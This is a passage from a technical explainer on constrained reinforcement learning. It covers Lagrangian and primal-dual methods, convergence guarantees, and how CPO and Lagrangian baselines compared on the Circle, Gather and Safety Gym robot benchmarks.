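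Knowing the optimal multiplier is still not enough to find the optimal policy. At $\lambda=0.2$ both routes are worth 20 after subtracting $\lambda$ times their cost, so a learner has no reason to prefer the coin flip to always taking the short route. At 0.19 it should always take the short route, and at 0.21 always the long one, so no fixed multiplier singles out the coin flip. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn against the scalarization fallacy, which is treating a CMDP as an ordinary problem with a fixed multiplier, even the optimal one. The two problems have the same optimal value at the optimal multiplier, where Spoor and colleagues call them equivalent, but the example shows that a policy can be optimal for the fixed-multiplier problem and not for the CMDP.

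### Why the duality gap is zero

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded, some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition), and policies can randomize freely. If the robot had to commit to one route, its best feasible return would be 20, while the minimum of $D$ would still be 25, leaving a gap of 5.

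The result is surprising because return is not a concave function of the policy, and non-concave problems often have a duality gap. Suppose a robot reaches a shortcut only by turning left at two junctions in a row, and it cannot go back after a wrong turn. A policy that always turns left reaches the shortcut with probability 1, and one that never turns left reaches it with probability 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that turns left half the time at each junction. It reaches the shortcut with probability 0.25, which is less than 0.5, the average for the two original policies.

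The difficulty disappears if we average where the policies spend their time instead. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Return and cost are both linear in this quantity:

$$J_R(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

The set of all $\mu_\pi$ is convex, so any average $\mu$ of two of them is itself $\mu_\pi$ for some policy $\pi$. That policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$. At the first junction, the new policy turns left half the time. Only the always-left policy reaches the second junction, so the new policy always turns left there and reaches the shortcut with probability 0.5.

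Paternain and colleagues use this to show that the best return is a concave function of the limit. If one policy is best for a limit of 10 and another for a limit of 40, averaging their $\mu$ gives a policy with a cost of at most 25 and a return halfway between theirs. Because the curve is concave, some straight line touches it at $d$ and never falls below it. The line's slope is the optimal multiplier, and its height at $d$ is the lowest value of $D$, so the gap is zero.

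Slater's condition keeps the line from being vertical. Ding and colleagues state the resulting bound on the optimal multiplier:

$$\lambda^\star\le\frac{J_R(\pi^\star)-J_R(\bar\pi)}{d-J_C(\bar\pi)},$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the optimal policy and $\bar\pi$ is any policy strictly below the limit. With the long route as $\bar\pi$, the bound is $(25-20)/25=0.2$, which is exact. If the safest policy had a cost of 24.9 and the same return as the long route, the bound would be 250 times higher. Tasks whose limit is barely achievable can therefore need very large multipliers.

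*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that constrained reinforcement learning is, in principle, no harder than unconstrained reinforcement learning, apart from the search for the multiplier. In practice, the search also depends on what the policy network can represent and how well training optimizes it.

### What changes with a neural network

A network with finitely many weights can only approximate the full set of policies. Suppose that for every policy, some setting of the weights comes within $\epsilon$ of it in every state, where $\epsilon$ is the summed difference in action probabilities. If rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, Paternain and colleagues show that the lowest value of the network's dual function falls short of the true optimum by at most

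$$(1+\lambda_\epsilon)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\lambda_\epsilon$ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. With $\epsilon=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda_\epsilon=0.2$, the shortfall is at most 1.2, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100.

That number is much more informative than CPO's allowed excess, but few practical networks meet the condition. As Paternain and colleagues acknowledge, a network for continuous actions usually outputs only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a bell curve. The curve has a single peak, so if a robot should steer left half the time and right half the time to get around a pillar, a curve centred between the two directions steers it into the pillar.

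The convergence result also assumes that, for every $\lambda$, the learning algorithm gets within a fixed error of the best achievable value. Then alternating between training a policy and adjusting $\lambda$ brings the dual function $D$ close to its minimum, and the number of $\lambda$ updates needed is inversely proportional to the chosen tolerance. The result applies to the value of $D$ and does not limit the cost of the current policy. In the two-route example, $\lambda$ can be optimal while the robot always takes the short route, at twice the permitted cost.

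Paternain and colleagues tested the theory on a small grid where an agent could cross a river by a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one, and had to avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. The duality gap effectively vanished when they solved the inner problem exactly with a shortest-path algorithm, and shrank more slowly when they took a single policy-gradient step per update. They also made the agent treat groups of neighbouring squares as one state, and the gap grew with the size of the groups. With very large groups, the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

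### Learning the policy and the price together

Training a policy to completion before every change in $\lambda$ would be very slow. In 2005, Vivek Borkar showed how to adjust both at once by giving them different learning rates. The critic, which estimates values, learns fastest, the policy more slowly, and $\lambda$ slowest. The policy therefore has time to adapt to each value of $\lambda$ before $\lambda$ moves noticeably, so $\lambda$ in effect follows the slope of $D$ downhill. That slope is $d-J_C(\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the best policy for the current $\lambda$, so the update raises $\lambda$ when cost is above the limit.

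Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied the argument to deep reinforcement learning. If $\alpha_k$ is the learning rate for $\lambda$ at update $k$ and $\beta_k$ is the rate for the policy, their conditions are

$$\sum_k\alpha_k=\sum_k\beta_k=\infty,\qquad \sum_k(\alpha_k^2+\beta_k^2)<\infty,\qquad \frac{\alpha_k}{\beta_k}\to 0.$$

The infinite sums let $\lambda$ and the policy move as far as they need to, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise die out. For example, $\alpha_k=1/k$ for $\lambda$ and $\beta_k=1/k^{0.6}$ for the policy meet these conditions. The learning rate for $\lambda$ is then about 6% of the policy's after 1,000 updates and 1% after 100,000.

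The RCPO algorithm trains the policy and critic on the penalized reward $r-\lambda c$. It updates $\lambda$ using the original constraint, which need not be on a discounted sum. It could limit the average torque in a robot's motors or the probability of a crash, for example. The discounted penalty only guides training towards policies that meet the original constraint.

Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a feasible policy if every local minimum of the discounted penalty is feasible. Under this assumption, a learner that only minimized the penalty could not get stuck above the limit. They consider the assumption plausible for a torque limit, since a robot that applies no torque is feasible and minimizes both the discounted penalty and the constrained quantity. The assumption is harder to accept for a robot that can get trapped between hazards. Even when it holds, the final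 policy may be only locally optimal for reward.

In the RCPO experiments, six simulated robots had to keep average torque below 25%. The table compares RCPO with PPO trained with a fixed penalty of 0.1.

| Robot | Torque, fixed penalty | Reward, fixed penalty | Torque, RCPO | Reward, RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 32.8% | 16.5 | 24.0% | 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 13.6% | 823.5 | 25.2% | 591.6 |
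| Hopper | 15.7% | 865.9 | 26.0% | 1,138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.5% | 1,151.8 | 24.3% | 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 13.9% | −0.4 | 26.7% | 1,547.1 |
| Ant | 16.6% | 1,012.2 | 15.2% | 1,031.5 |

The same fixed penalty was too weak for two robots and made HalfCheetah almost useless. RCPO's torque was near or below the limit on all six robots, though slightly over it on three. On Walker2d, the fixed penalty gave less torque and more reward than RCPO. The small excesses do not contradict the theorem, which only describes what happens after infinitely many updates.

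The main weakness of this type of result is that it does not bound how long convergence takes. Ding and colleagues object that convergence could be arbitrarily slow and that cost could exceed the limit at any finite time. *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) notes that Borkar's ordering of the learning rates does not specify which exact rates would give a finite-time guarantee. *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2023) later provided a finite-time analysis for long-run average cost, but with a critic that is linear in fixed features.

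### PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian step by step

The two standard algorithms share a simple loop:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their total cost to get an estimate $\hat J_C$.
2. Update the multiplier with learning rate $\alpha$:
$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha(\hat J_C-d)\big).$$
3. Estimate the reward advantage $A_R$ and the cost advantage $A_C$, and combine them:
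$$A=\frac{A_R-\lambda A_C}{1+\lambda}.$$
4. Take an ordinary PPO or TRPO step, using $A$ in place of the reward advantage.

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ makes the weights on reward and cost add up to 1, so a large multiplier shifts the emphasis to cost without increasing the overall scale of the advantage. The division does not change an exact TRPO step, because the trust region fixes the step's length regardless of that scale.

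The documentation of SafePO, another open-source library, gives an example in *Lagrangian Methods*, with $\lambda=0.001$, $\alpha=0.035$, a limit of 25 and a measured cost of 50. By the formula in step 2, the new multiplier is

$$0.001+0.035\times(50-25)=0.876.$$

The combined advantage then weights reward at 53% and cost at 47%, so one bad batch can drastically change the robot's priorities.

SafePO passes the update through Adam instead of using the plain formula. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. On the first update, that estimate equals the gradient's own size, so $\lambda$ moves by the learning rate alone and becomes about 0.036, which gives cost a weight of 3.5%. The result would be the same if the measured cost were 500. If the measured cost stayed at 50, $\lambda$ would take 25 updates to reach 0.876. That is 500,000 steps at 20,000 steps per update,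 the setting in an example configuration for OmniSafe.

Adam also averages recent gradients, so $\lambda$ can keep rising after the robot has become safe. If cost dropped from 50 to 15 after those 25 updates, $\lambda$ would rise for about 11 more updates under Adam's usual settings. OmniSafe's documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* gives the plain formula, but the software lets users choose the optimizer, so the same learning rate can have very different effects in two experiments. The page also warns that a high learning rate or initial multiplier may lead to low reward, and low values to violations.

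Neither library's listed settings follow the two-timescale theory, which requires the ratio of the learning rate for $\lambda$ to the policy's learning rate to approach zero. SafePO gives constant rates of 0.035 for $\lambda$ and 0.0003 for the policy, so the ratio stays fixed. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the policy takes many gradient steps for each step of $\lambda$. OmniSafe can reduce the network's learning rate during training, but the rate for $\lambda$ would then have to fall even faster for the ratio to approach zero.

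### How a correct average can hide violations

Most finite-time guarantees for Lagrangian methods cover primal-dual algorithms, which alternate between a policy step and a $\lambda$ step as PPO-Lagrangian does. These guarantees apply to the average over all the policies from training. In the two-route example, suppose the robot always learns the best policy for the current $\lambda$, which starts at 0.19 and has a learning rate of 0.001. The robot takes the short route, at a cost of 50, and $\lambda$ rises to 0.215. It then takes the long route, at a cost of 0, and $\lambda$ falls back to 0.19, so the cycle repeats forever.

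The average cost and average return are both exactly 25, so on average the algorithm has found the optimum. The multiplier $\lambda$ also stays within 0.015 of its correct value, 0.2. Yet the policies alternate between a cost of 50, twice the permitted level, and a cost of 0, so the cost of the final policy depends on when training stops. A smaller learning rate would bring $\lambda$ closer to 0.2, but the policies would still alternate in this way.

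The guarantee does apply to a mixture policy, which stores every policy from training and draws one at random for each episode. For this robot, that amounts to the optimal coin flip. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that storing all the policies takes a lot of memory and that the one drawn may violate the constraint badly. If an engineer drew one policy and installed it permanently, the robot would have an even chance of always running at a cost of 50. In practice, people deploy the last policy, which the guarantee does not cover.

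Error cancellation weakens results about safety during training in the same way, unless those results bound cost regret. If cost regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the share of episodes that violate the constraint by more than any fixed amount must shrink towards zero.

### Removing the oscillation

In the example, the oscillation arises because the best policy jumps from one extreme to the other as $\lambda$ passes 0.2. Researchers have mainly tried to make the policy respond more smoothly. The augmented Lagrangian, a classic method in constrained optimization, does so with a quadratic penalty:

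$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)-\frac{1}{2\alpha}\Big[\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)\Big]^2.$$

The price now rises with the policy's own cost, so the robot uses the short route only until the price reaches 0.2. Another approach, entropy regularization, adds a bonus for randomness in the choice of actions, which makes a mixture of routes the best response to any price. Starting at $\lambda=0.19$ with a learning rate of 0.001, and with an entropy bonus of weight 1, the costs are:

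| Update | Plain Lagrangian | Entropy bonus | Augmented Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 31.1 | 35 |
| 2 | 0 | 27.4 | 25 |
| 3 | 50 | 25.9 | 25 |
| 4 | 0 | 25.3 | 25 |

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, used the augmented Lagrangian to prove that cost regret grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. Their method applies to small problems with finitely many states and actions and a fixed episode length. Before learning starts, it also needs a policy that is strictly below the cost limit, and the size of that policy's margin. The agent repeats this policy for many episodes to model its environment before it begins to explore. Müller and colleagues consider this requirement realistic for tasks such as car racing, where a very slow driver could stay on the track.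 The inner problem is no longer ordinary reinforcement learning, so each episode requires a more elaborate computation.

Ding and colleagues kept the simpler primal-dual structure, with one learning rate for both the policy and $\lambda$. Their regularized method adds an entropy bonus and pulls $\lambda$ slightly towards zero at each update. They proved that the last iterate comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimal return and of the limit after a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon^6$, up to logarithmic factors. Because of the pull on $\lambda$, the updates settle with cost above the limit by $\tau\lambda$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the regularization. They showed that training with a slightly stricter limit can remove this remaining violation.

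Their other method takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and uses it to update from the original point. In theory, it needs far fewer updates, with the number growing only as the square of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. This result requires that every state have some chance of being the starting state and that all optimal policies have the same state-visit frequencies. The rate also depends on a problem-specific constant that may be very unfavourable. In a small simulation, the standard primal-dual method oscillated and ended with a policy over the limit. The regularized method's oscillation died out, and the trial-step method hardly oscillated. A PID-controlled multiplier, which reacts to changes in cost as well as its level, was also steady but earned much less reward.

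These results assume exact knowledge of each policy's return and cost, or estimates with small errors. In 2024, Müller and colleagues extended the regularized method to several constraints and to an agent that has to learn how its environment works. They proved that cost regret over $K$ episodes grows no faster than $K^{0.93}$, the first such proof for an efficient primal-dual algorithm. The resulting bound on the average excess per episode falls very slowly. Ignoring constants, it is 0.38 after a million episodes and reaches 0.1 only after about $10^{14}$.

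Their simulation was more encouraging. They generated a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and made reward and safety conflict. The standard method kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran it, and changing its learning rate affected how fast it oscillated but didn't make the oscillations smaller. The regularized method settled. However, they chose its settings by experiment, because the settings from the proof would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

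Müller and colleagues note that no method can avoid every violation in this setting without further assumptions, because an agent cannot know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it. A method can at best make violations rare. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) improved the bound from $K^{0.93}$ to $\sqrt K$ with an efficient primal-dual method. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) goes further by training with a safety margin that shrinks over time, so that cost regret barely grows with the number of episodes.

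An algorithm that ends with a good policy has not necessarily been safe during training. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) stresses that the criteria are not interchangeable. A guarantee for every policy after some point limits cost regret, but a guarantee for only the final policy the algorithm returns does not.

Two papers from 2026 bring last-iterate guarantees closer to practical algorithms. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) combine the quadratic penalty with standard policy-gradient methods in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. Their later paper uses an entropy bonus and regularizes $\lambda$, as Ding and colleagues do, but it improves the convergence rate and drops the assumption that training can start in any state. Its method trains the first policy to high accuracy, then takes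 one policy step per $\lambda$ update.

The table shows how computation grows as the permitted error $\epsilon$ shrinks, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With $\gamma=0.99$, a budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 is a discounted budget of 2.5, so an error of 0.1 is 4% of it.

| Method | Growth | At $\epsilon=0.1$ | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularized | $1/\epsilon^6$ | 1,000,000 | One constraint |
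| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | $1/\epsilon^{10}$ | 10,000,000,000 | Several constraints, fixed episode length |
| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | $1/\epsilon^6$ | 1,000,000 | Several constraints, any state can be the start |
| Lu and colleagues, entropy bonus | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | 3,200 | Several constraints, accurate first policy |

All these rates are for policies that store a separate probability for every action in every state. Ding and colleagues and both 2026 papers also cover log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features. These results require the features to describe the problem accurately enough. For the fastest method, the approximation error must shrink with $\epsilon^4$, to the order of 0.0001 at $\epsilon=0.1$. The proofs do not extend to neural networks, but Lu and colleagues ran their augmented Lagrangian method with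 PPO and a neural network on simulated robot tasks, where it performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

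## Two head-to-head tests with opposite results

CPO's theorem applies to every update, while most guarantees for Lagrangian methods apply to an average of policies or to the end of a long training run. If CPO's assumptions roughly hold, it should be safer during training, and the experiments published with it in 2017 supported this. But in a larger test two years later, run by a team that included CPO's lead author, Joshua Achiam, CPO exceeded the cost limit on nearly every task, while the Lagrangian methods came close to meeting it.

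### Circle and Gather

Achiam and colleagues used two tasks in 2017. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running around a large circle, but it must stay inside a narrow strip that passes through the circle's centre. If the robot is at $(x,y)$ with velocity $v$, its reward and cost at each step are

$$r=\frac{v^\top(-y,\,x)}{1+\big|\sqrt{x^2+y^2}-R\big|},\qquad c=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |x|>x_{\lim}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

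where $R$ is the radius of the circle and $x_{\lim}$ is half the width of the strip. For the four-legged robot known as the ant, $R=10$ and $x_{\lim}=3$. An ant that ran around the circle at a steady speed would be outside the strip about 81% of the time. The best permitted path goes up one edge of the strip and down the other, and it pays much less. On the circle the ant earns 10 times its speed at each step, but halfway along an edge it earns only 0.375 times its speed. There are no walls, so only the cost discourages the robot from leaving the strip.

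In Gather, the robot earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. There are two apples and eight bombs for the simplest robot, a point that moves on a plane, and eight of each for the ant. If the ant falls over, it loses 10 and the episode ends.

The third robot was a simple humanoid, which the team trained only on Circle. That left five experiments:

| Experiment | Steps per episode | Cost limit $d$ | Full-length episodes per batch | Random seeds |
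|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 5 | 770–1,000 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 10 | 200 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | 0.1 | 3,333 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 0.2 | 200 | 10 |

(A random seed fixes the chance events in a training run, so ten seeds means ten repetitions.)

The Lagrangian baseline, which Achiam and colleagues call primal-dual optimization, is in effect TRPO-Lagrangian. It used the same trust region, line search and networks as CPO. The main difference was that the baseline adjusted $\lambda$ gradually, at a constant learning rate, while CPO recomputed it at every update. Any difference in the results should therefore come from how the two methods set $\lambda$.

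The evidence is a set of learning curves averaged over seeds. CPO brought cost almost directly to the limit in all five experiments and held it there, most precisely with the point robot. The baseline usually ended within the limit, but often let cost rise too high or pushed it too low along the way. It failed most clearly on Ant-Circle, where the ant could hardly run for about 350 updates, so it stayed roughly within the limit and little pushed $\lambda$ up. When the ant learned to run, cost jumped before $\lambda$ had risen enough to restrain it. CPO earned about as much reward as the baseline or more, so its better control of cost did not come from excessive caution.

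The baseline's learning rate probably made it look worse than it had to. Achiam and colleagues tried 0.001 and 0.01 and reported results for 0.01, which worked better. They used that one rate for tasks with very different costs. If an ant on Circle were 50 over its limit, $\lambda$ would rise by 0.5 per update, but if an ant on Gather hit one bomb per episode, it would be 0.8 over its limit and $\lambda$ would rise by only 0.008. After 125 such updates on Gather, $\lambda$ would reach 1, and a bomb would still cancel only a tenth of the reward for an apple.

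In both point experiments, the team also tried starting the multiplier $\lambda$ at 1,000 instead of 0, intending it to fall as needed. This kept the robot within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward. At a learning rate of 0.01, $\lambda$ could hardly fall. On Point-Circle, where the limit is 5, it could fall by at most 0.05 per update even if the robot had no cost, so reaching zero would take at least 20,000 updates, or a billion steps. On Point-Gather it would take a million updates. This variant was in practice a fixed penalty of nearly 1,000, so its low reward is weak evidence against starting with a high multiplier.

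### The cost in the plots

Four of the five experiments plotted the shaped cost $C^+$, which adds the predicted risk of entering an unsafe state to the true cost. Both methods constrained $C^+$, so the comparison was fair in that respect, but the curves do not show how often the robots were unsafe. On Ant-Circle, for example, an ant that never left the strip but had an average predicted risk of 2% would accumulate a shaped cost of 10 over 500 steps, which equals the limit. A baseline curve could therefore be above the limit even if the true cost was well below it. Only Point-Gather, which had no shaping, compared the two methods on true cost.

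Achiam and colleagues did check the true cost of CPO itself on the two ant tasks, with and without shaping. Without shaping, CPO was still close to the limit, and shaping removed almost all of the remaining excess. This comparison is the only 2017 evidence that isolates the effect of the learned failure predictor, a small network that estimates risk.

### Fixed penalties

A separate test on Ant-Circle compared CPO with TRPO trained on reward minus a fixed multiple of the shaped cost. With a penalty of 1, the ant pursued reward and incurred a very high cost. With a penalty of 5, it minimized cost and never learned to earn reward.

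The reward formula may explain why the usable range was so narrow. An ant running around the circle at a speed of 1 would earn a reward of 10 per step. Outside the strip, its shaped cost would be close to 2 per step: 1 for being in the unsafe area and nearly 1 for the predicted risk of being there soon. A penalty of 1 would leave a net reward of about 8, so the ant would still get a high reward while ignoring the strip. A penalty of 5 would leave a net reward of about zero, or a negative one for an ant that had not yet learned to run that fast.

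This is evidence against choosing a penalty in advance, but not against Lagrangian methods, which can move $\lambda$ to a value between 1 and 5 during training. It does suggest that if these methods raise $\lambda$ too high while the robot is still clumsy, the robot may never discover the behaviour that would make the task worthwhile.

### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues' 2019 benchmark combines three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty into 18 constrained environments. Point can turn and move forwards or backwards. Car has two wheels that it must coordinate to steer. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must first learn to walk. All three sense nearby objects through simulated lidar, which measures distances with light.

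The tasks are Goal, in which the robot drives or walks to a series of places, Button, in which it presses the highlighted one of several buttons, and Push, in which it pushes a box to a target. All three have hazard areas on the floor, with more at level 2 than at level 1. Level 2 also adds fragile vases in Goal and fixed pillars in Push. In Button, the robot must also avoid pressing the wrong buttons and touching moving objects called gremlins. Each unsafe step adds 1 to a single cost, whatever the danger.

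The team trained TRPO, PPO, their Lagrangian versions and CPO with three seeds per environment. Every constrained method had a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Point and Car trained for $10^7$ steps in batches of 30 episodes, or about 330 updates. Doggo trained for $10^8$ steps in batches of 60 episodes, or about 1,670 updates. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand until it performed reasonably, and warn that the results do not show the best each class could do.

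To average over such different environments, they divided return and cost rate, as well as violation, by the scores of unconstrained PPO in the same environment. Return and violation come from the end of training. Averaged over the 18 environments, the scores were:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
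| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

Suppose PPO ended with a cost of 125 in some environment, 100 over the limit of 25. At these average scores, CPO would end at about 84, PPO-Lagrangian at 27.6 and TRPO-Lagrangian at 26.8. The small excesses of the Lagrangian methods do not necessarily mean that they missed the limit, because runs that end just below 25 do not offset runs that end just above it. Ray and colleagues therefore ask only that violation be within noise of zero.

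The averages conceal large differences between robots:

| Robot | Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348 | 0.054 | 0.278 |
| Point | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 | 0.014 | 0.274 |
| Point | CPO | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.514 |
| Doggo | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 0.021 | 0.218 |
| Doggo | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.277 |
| Doggo | CPO | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.878 |

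With Point, CPO earned as much reward as unconstrained PPO at about a third of the violation. With Doggo, CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did, even though PPO ignores cost. Violations with Car were close to those with Point, at 0.361 for CPO, 0.004 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.022 for TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO earned a reward of 0.794 with Car, and both Lagrangian methods earned about 0.37.

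PPO is an awkward baseline for methods built on TRPO. On the Point robot, unconstrained TRPO had a return of 1.436, so TRPO-Lagrangian kept about 39% of TRPO's reward, while PPO-Lagrangian kept 35% of PPO's. Most of the apparent gap between the two Lagrangian methods, 0.565 against 0.348, therefore comes from the underlying algorithms. CPO also looks a little better on Doggo when compared with TRPO. Unconstrained TRPO had a violation of 1.513 there, and CPO reduced it by about 30%.

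The normalization also makes the two difficulty levels hard to compare. PPO's cost was higher at level 2, so the same excess became a smaller fraction. The drop in CPO's violation from 0.757 at level 1 to 0.428 at level 2 therefore does not show that it was safer among more hazards. From level 1 to level 2, returns fell from 0.354 to 0.126 for PPO-Lagrangian and from 0.509 to 0.153 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

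Ray and colleagues recommend a set of six environments for researchers with less computing power. Four of the six use Point and five are at level 1, so the set is easier than the full benchmark. On this set, CPO scored a return of 1.021 and TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.565, compared with TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.331 on all 18 environments. A method tested only on the small set can look much more capable than it would on the full benchmark.

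### Who won depends on the ranking rule

The Lagrangian methods win because the ranking rule places every agent over the limit below every agent within it. Without that rule there is no overall winner, since CPO earned more than twice as much reward as either Lagrangian method but its violation was more than 20 times as large.

A designer could weigh the two by subtracting some multiple $p$ of violation from return. On the averages for all 18 environments, CPO would then beat TRPO-Lagrangian if

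$$0.784-0.593\,p\;>\;0.331-0.018\,p,$$

which holds for $p$ below about 0.79. In other words, CPO is preferable to someone who would give up less than 79% of PPO's reward to eliminate PPO's entire violation. But this brings back the fixed price that the cost limit was meant to replace. If 25 is a real requirement, such as a regulator's maximum, the extra reward is irrelevant.

One could also compare them by giving CPO a stricter limit, so that its actual cost came out near 25, and measuring its reward. Ray and colleagues used the same limit for every method, so their results cannot show whether CPO would still have earned more reward.

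The ranking rule is least informative for Doggo. PPO-Lagrangian meets the cost limit to within noise and ranks above CPO, but its return is 0.0, and TRPO-Lagrangian's is only 0.054. The unconstrained algorithms learned to walk and complete the tasks, so the robot can do both. Ray and colleagues conclude that the constrained methods struggled to learn safe locomotion. The 2017 ant with a fixed penalty of 5 similarly avoided cost without learning to earn reward. The multiplier may have risen before Doggo could walk, which would explain the low returns, but the scores alone cannot confirm this.

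### How far the two tests conflict

In *Safety Gym* (2019), the post announcing the benchmark, OpenAI called the results preliminary but described them as "overturning a previous result in the field". Ray and colleagues also write that their findings contradict the 2017 findings.

The two tests disagree mostly about CPO. In both, Lagrangian methods usually ended training near or within the limit. The 2017 criticism concerned their behavior earlier in training, such as the jump in cost on Ant-Circle. They could have had similar jumps in Safety Gym and still scored well, because neither final violation nor cost rate reliably reveals them. CPO held cost at the limit in the 2017 test but missed it almost everywhere in Safety Gym. Its cost rate there was also about two and a half times that of the Lagrangian methods, so it was less safe over training as a whole.

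In his 2021 dissertation, Achiam kept the 2017 findings but wrote that the story was complicated, and claimed only that CPO enforced constraints better in "these experiments". He still considered slow adaptation a key drawback of the Lagrangian approach. In his next project, he looked for a multiplier update that would react as fast as CPO and work across as many tasks as the Lagrangian methods.

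### What changed between the tests

| | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Circle, Gather | Goal, Button, Push |
| Layout | Fixed strip in Circle; new apples and bombs each episode in Gather | Random in every episode |
| Full-length episodes per batch | 50 to 3,333 | 30 or 60 |
| Policy network | Two layers, 64 and 32 units | Two layers, 256 units each |
| Failure predictor | In four of five experiments | None |
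| Lagrangian learning rate | Better of two values, same for all tasks | Tuned by hand |
| Measure of cost | Mostly curves of shaped cost | True cost at the end, and cost rate |
| Seeds | 5 or 10 | 3 |

An obvious possible explanation for the opposite results is the removal of the failure predictor, which had given CPO a safety margin and an early warning. However, CPO had nearly met the limit without the predictor on the two ant tasks, so removing it would have to matter much more in Safety Gym. Neither test included CPO with the predictor on the Safety Gym tasks. The Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym also lacked the margin that the Lagrangian baseline had in 2017, yet they still came close to the limit.

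Tuning could explain why the Lagrangian methods did better than before. The 2017 baseline used a single learning rate for tasks whose costs differed by a factor of 100, while in 2019 the team adjusted the settings by hand. Achiam warns in the dissertation's introduction to deep learning that reported differences between methods often come from subtle, undeclared differences in tuning. Better tuning of the Lagrangian methods would not explain why CPO broke its limit, though. Tuning could explain that only if CPO's own settings were poorly suited to the new tasks, which is possible given the caveat about hand-tuning.

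The change in how the researchers measured cost could have a similar effect. It would hide temporary violations by the Lagrangian methods. It also replaced a shaped cost with the true cost, but true cost is never higher than shaped cost, so for the same behaviour that switch could only have made CPO look safer.

The remaining possible explanation is the tasks themselves, since Ray and colleagues infer that the new environments are harder than those in which CPO had been tested. Randomized layouts probably contribute, because a robot can't learn one safe route and repeat it, and because cost varies more between episodes. That variation makes CPO's cost estimate noisier when a batch has only 30 episodes. If the cost of individual episodes had a standard deviation of 30, the average over 30 episodes would have a standard error of about 5.5, or 22% of the limit. With 3,333 episodes, as on Point-Gather,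 it would be about 0.5. This noise can make the estimate too high or too low, so it cannot easily explain a cost that stays far above the limit.

No single feature of the tasks explains the opposite results. CPO controlled cost on Humanoid-Circle even though episodes lasted 1,000 steps, as in Safety Gym, and a batch had only 50 episodes. It failed even with Point, a simple robot, where its violation was 0.353. A strict limit was not the cause either, because Humanoid-Circle's limit of 10 per 1,000 undiscounted steps is tighter than Safety Gym's 25. The 2019 test changed the tasks, layouts, networks and predictor together, and no run changed only one of them.

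### The approximation-error explanation

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors. In his dissertation, Achiam more specifically suspected that the surrogate, CPO's estimate of the next policy's cost, was wrong, because the experiments indicated that CPO had constrained it correctly and yet the actual cost was too high. The same kind of failure occurs in the hall-and-room example.

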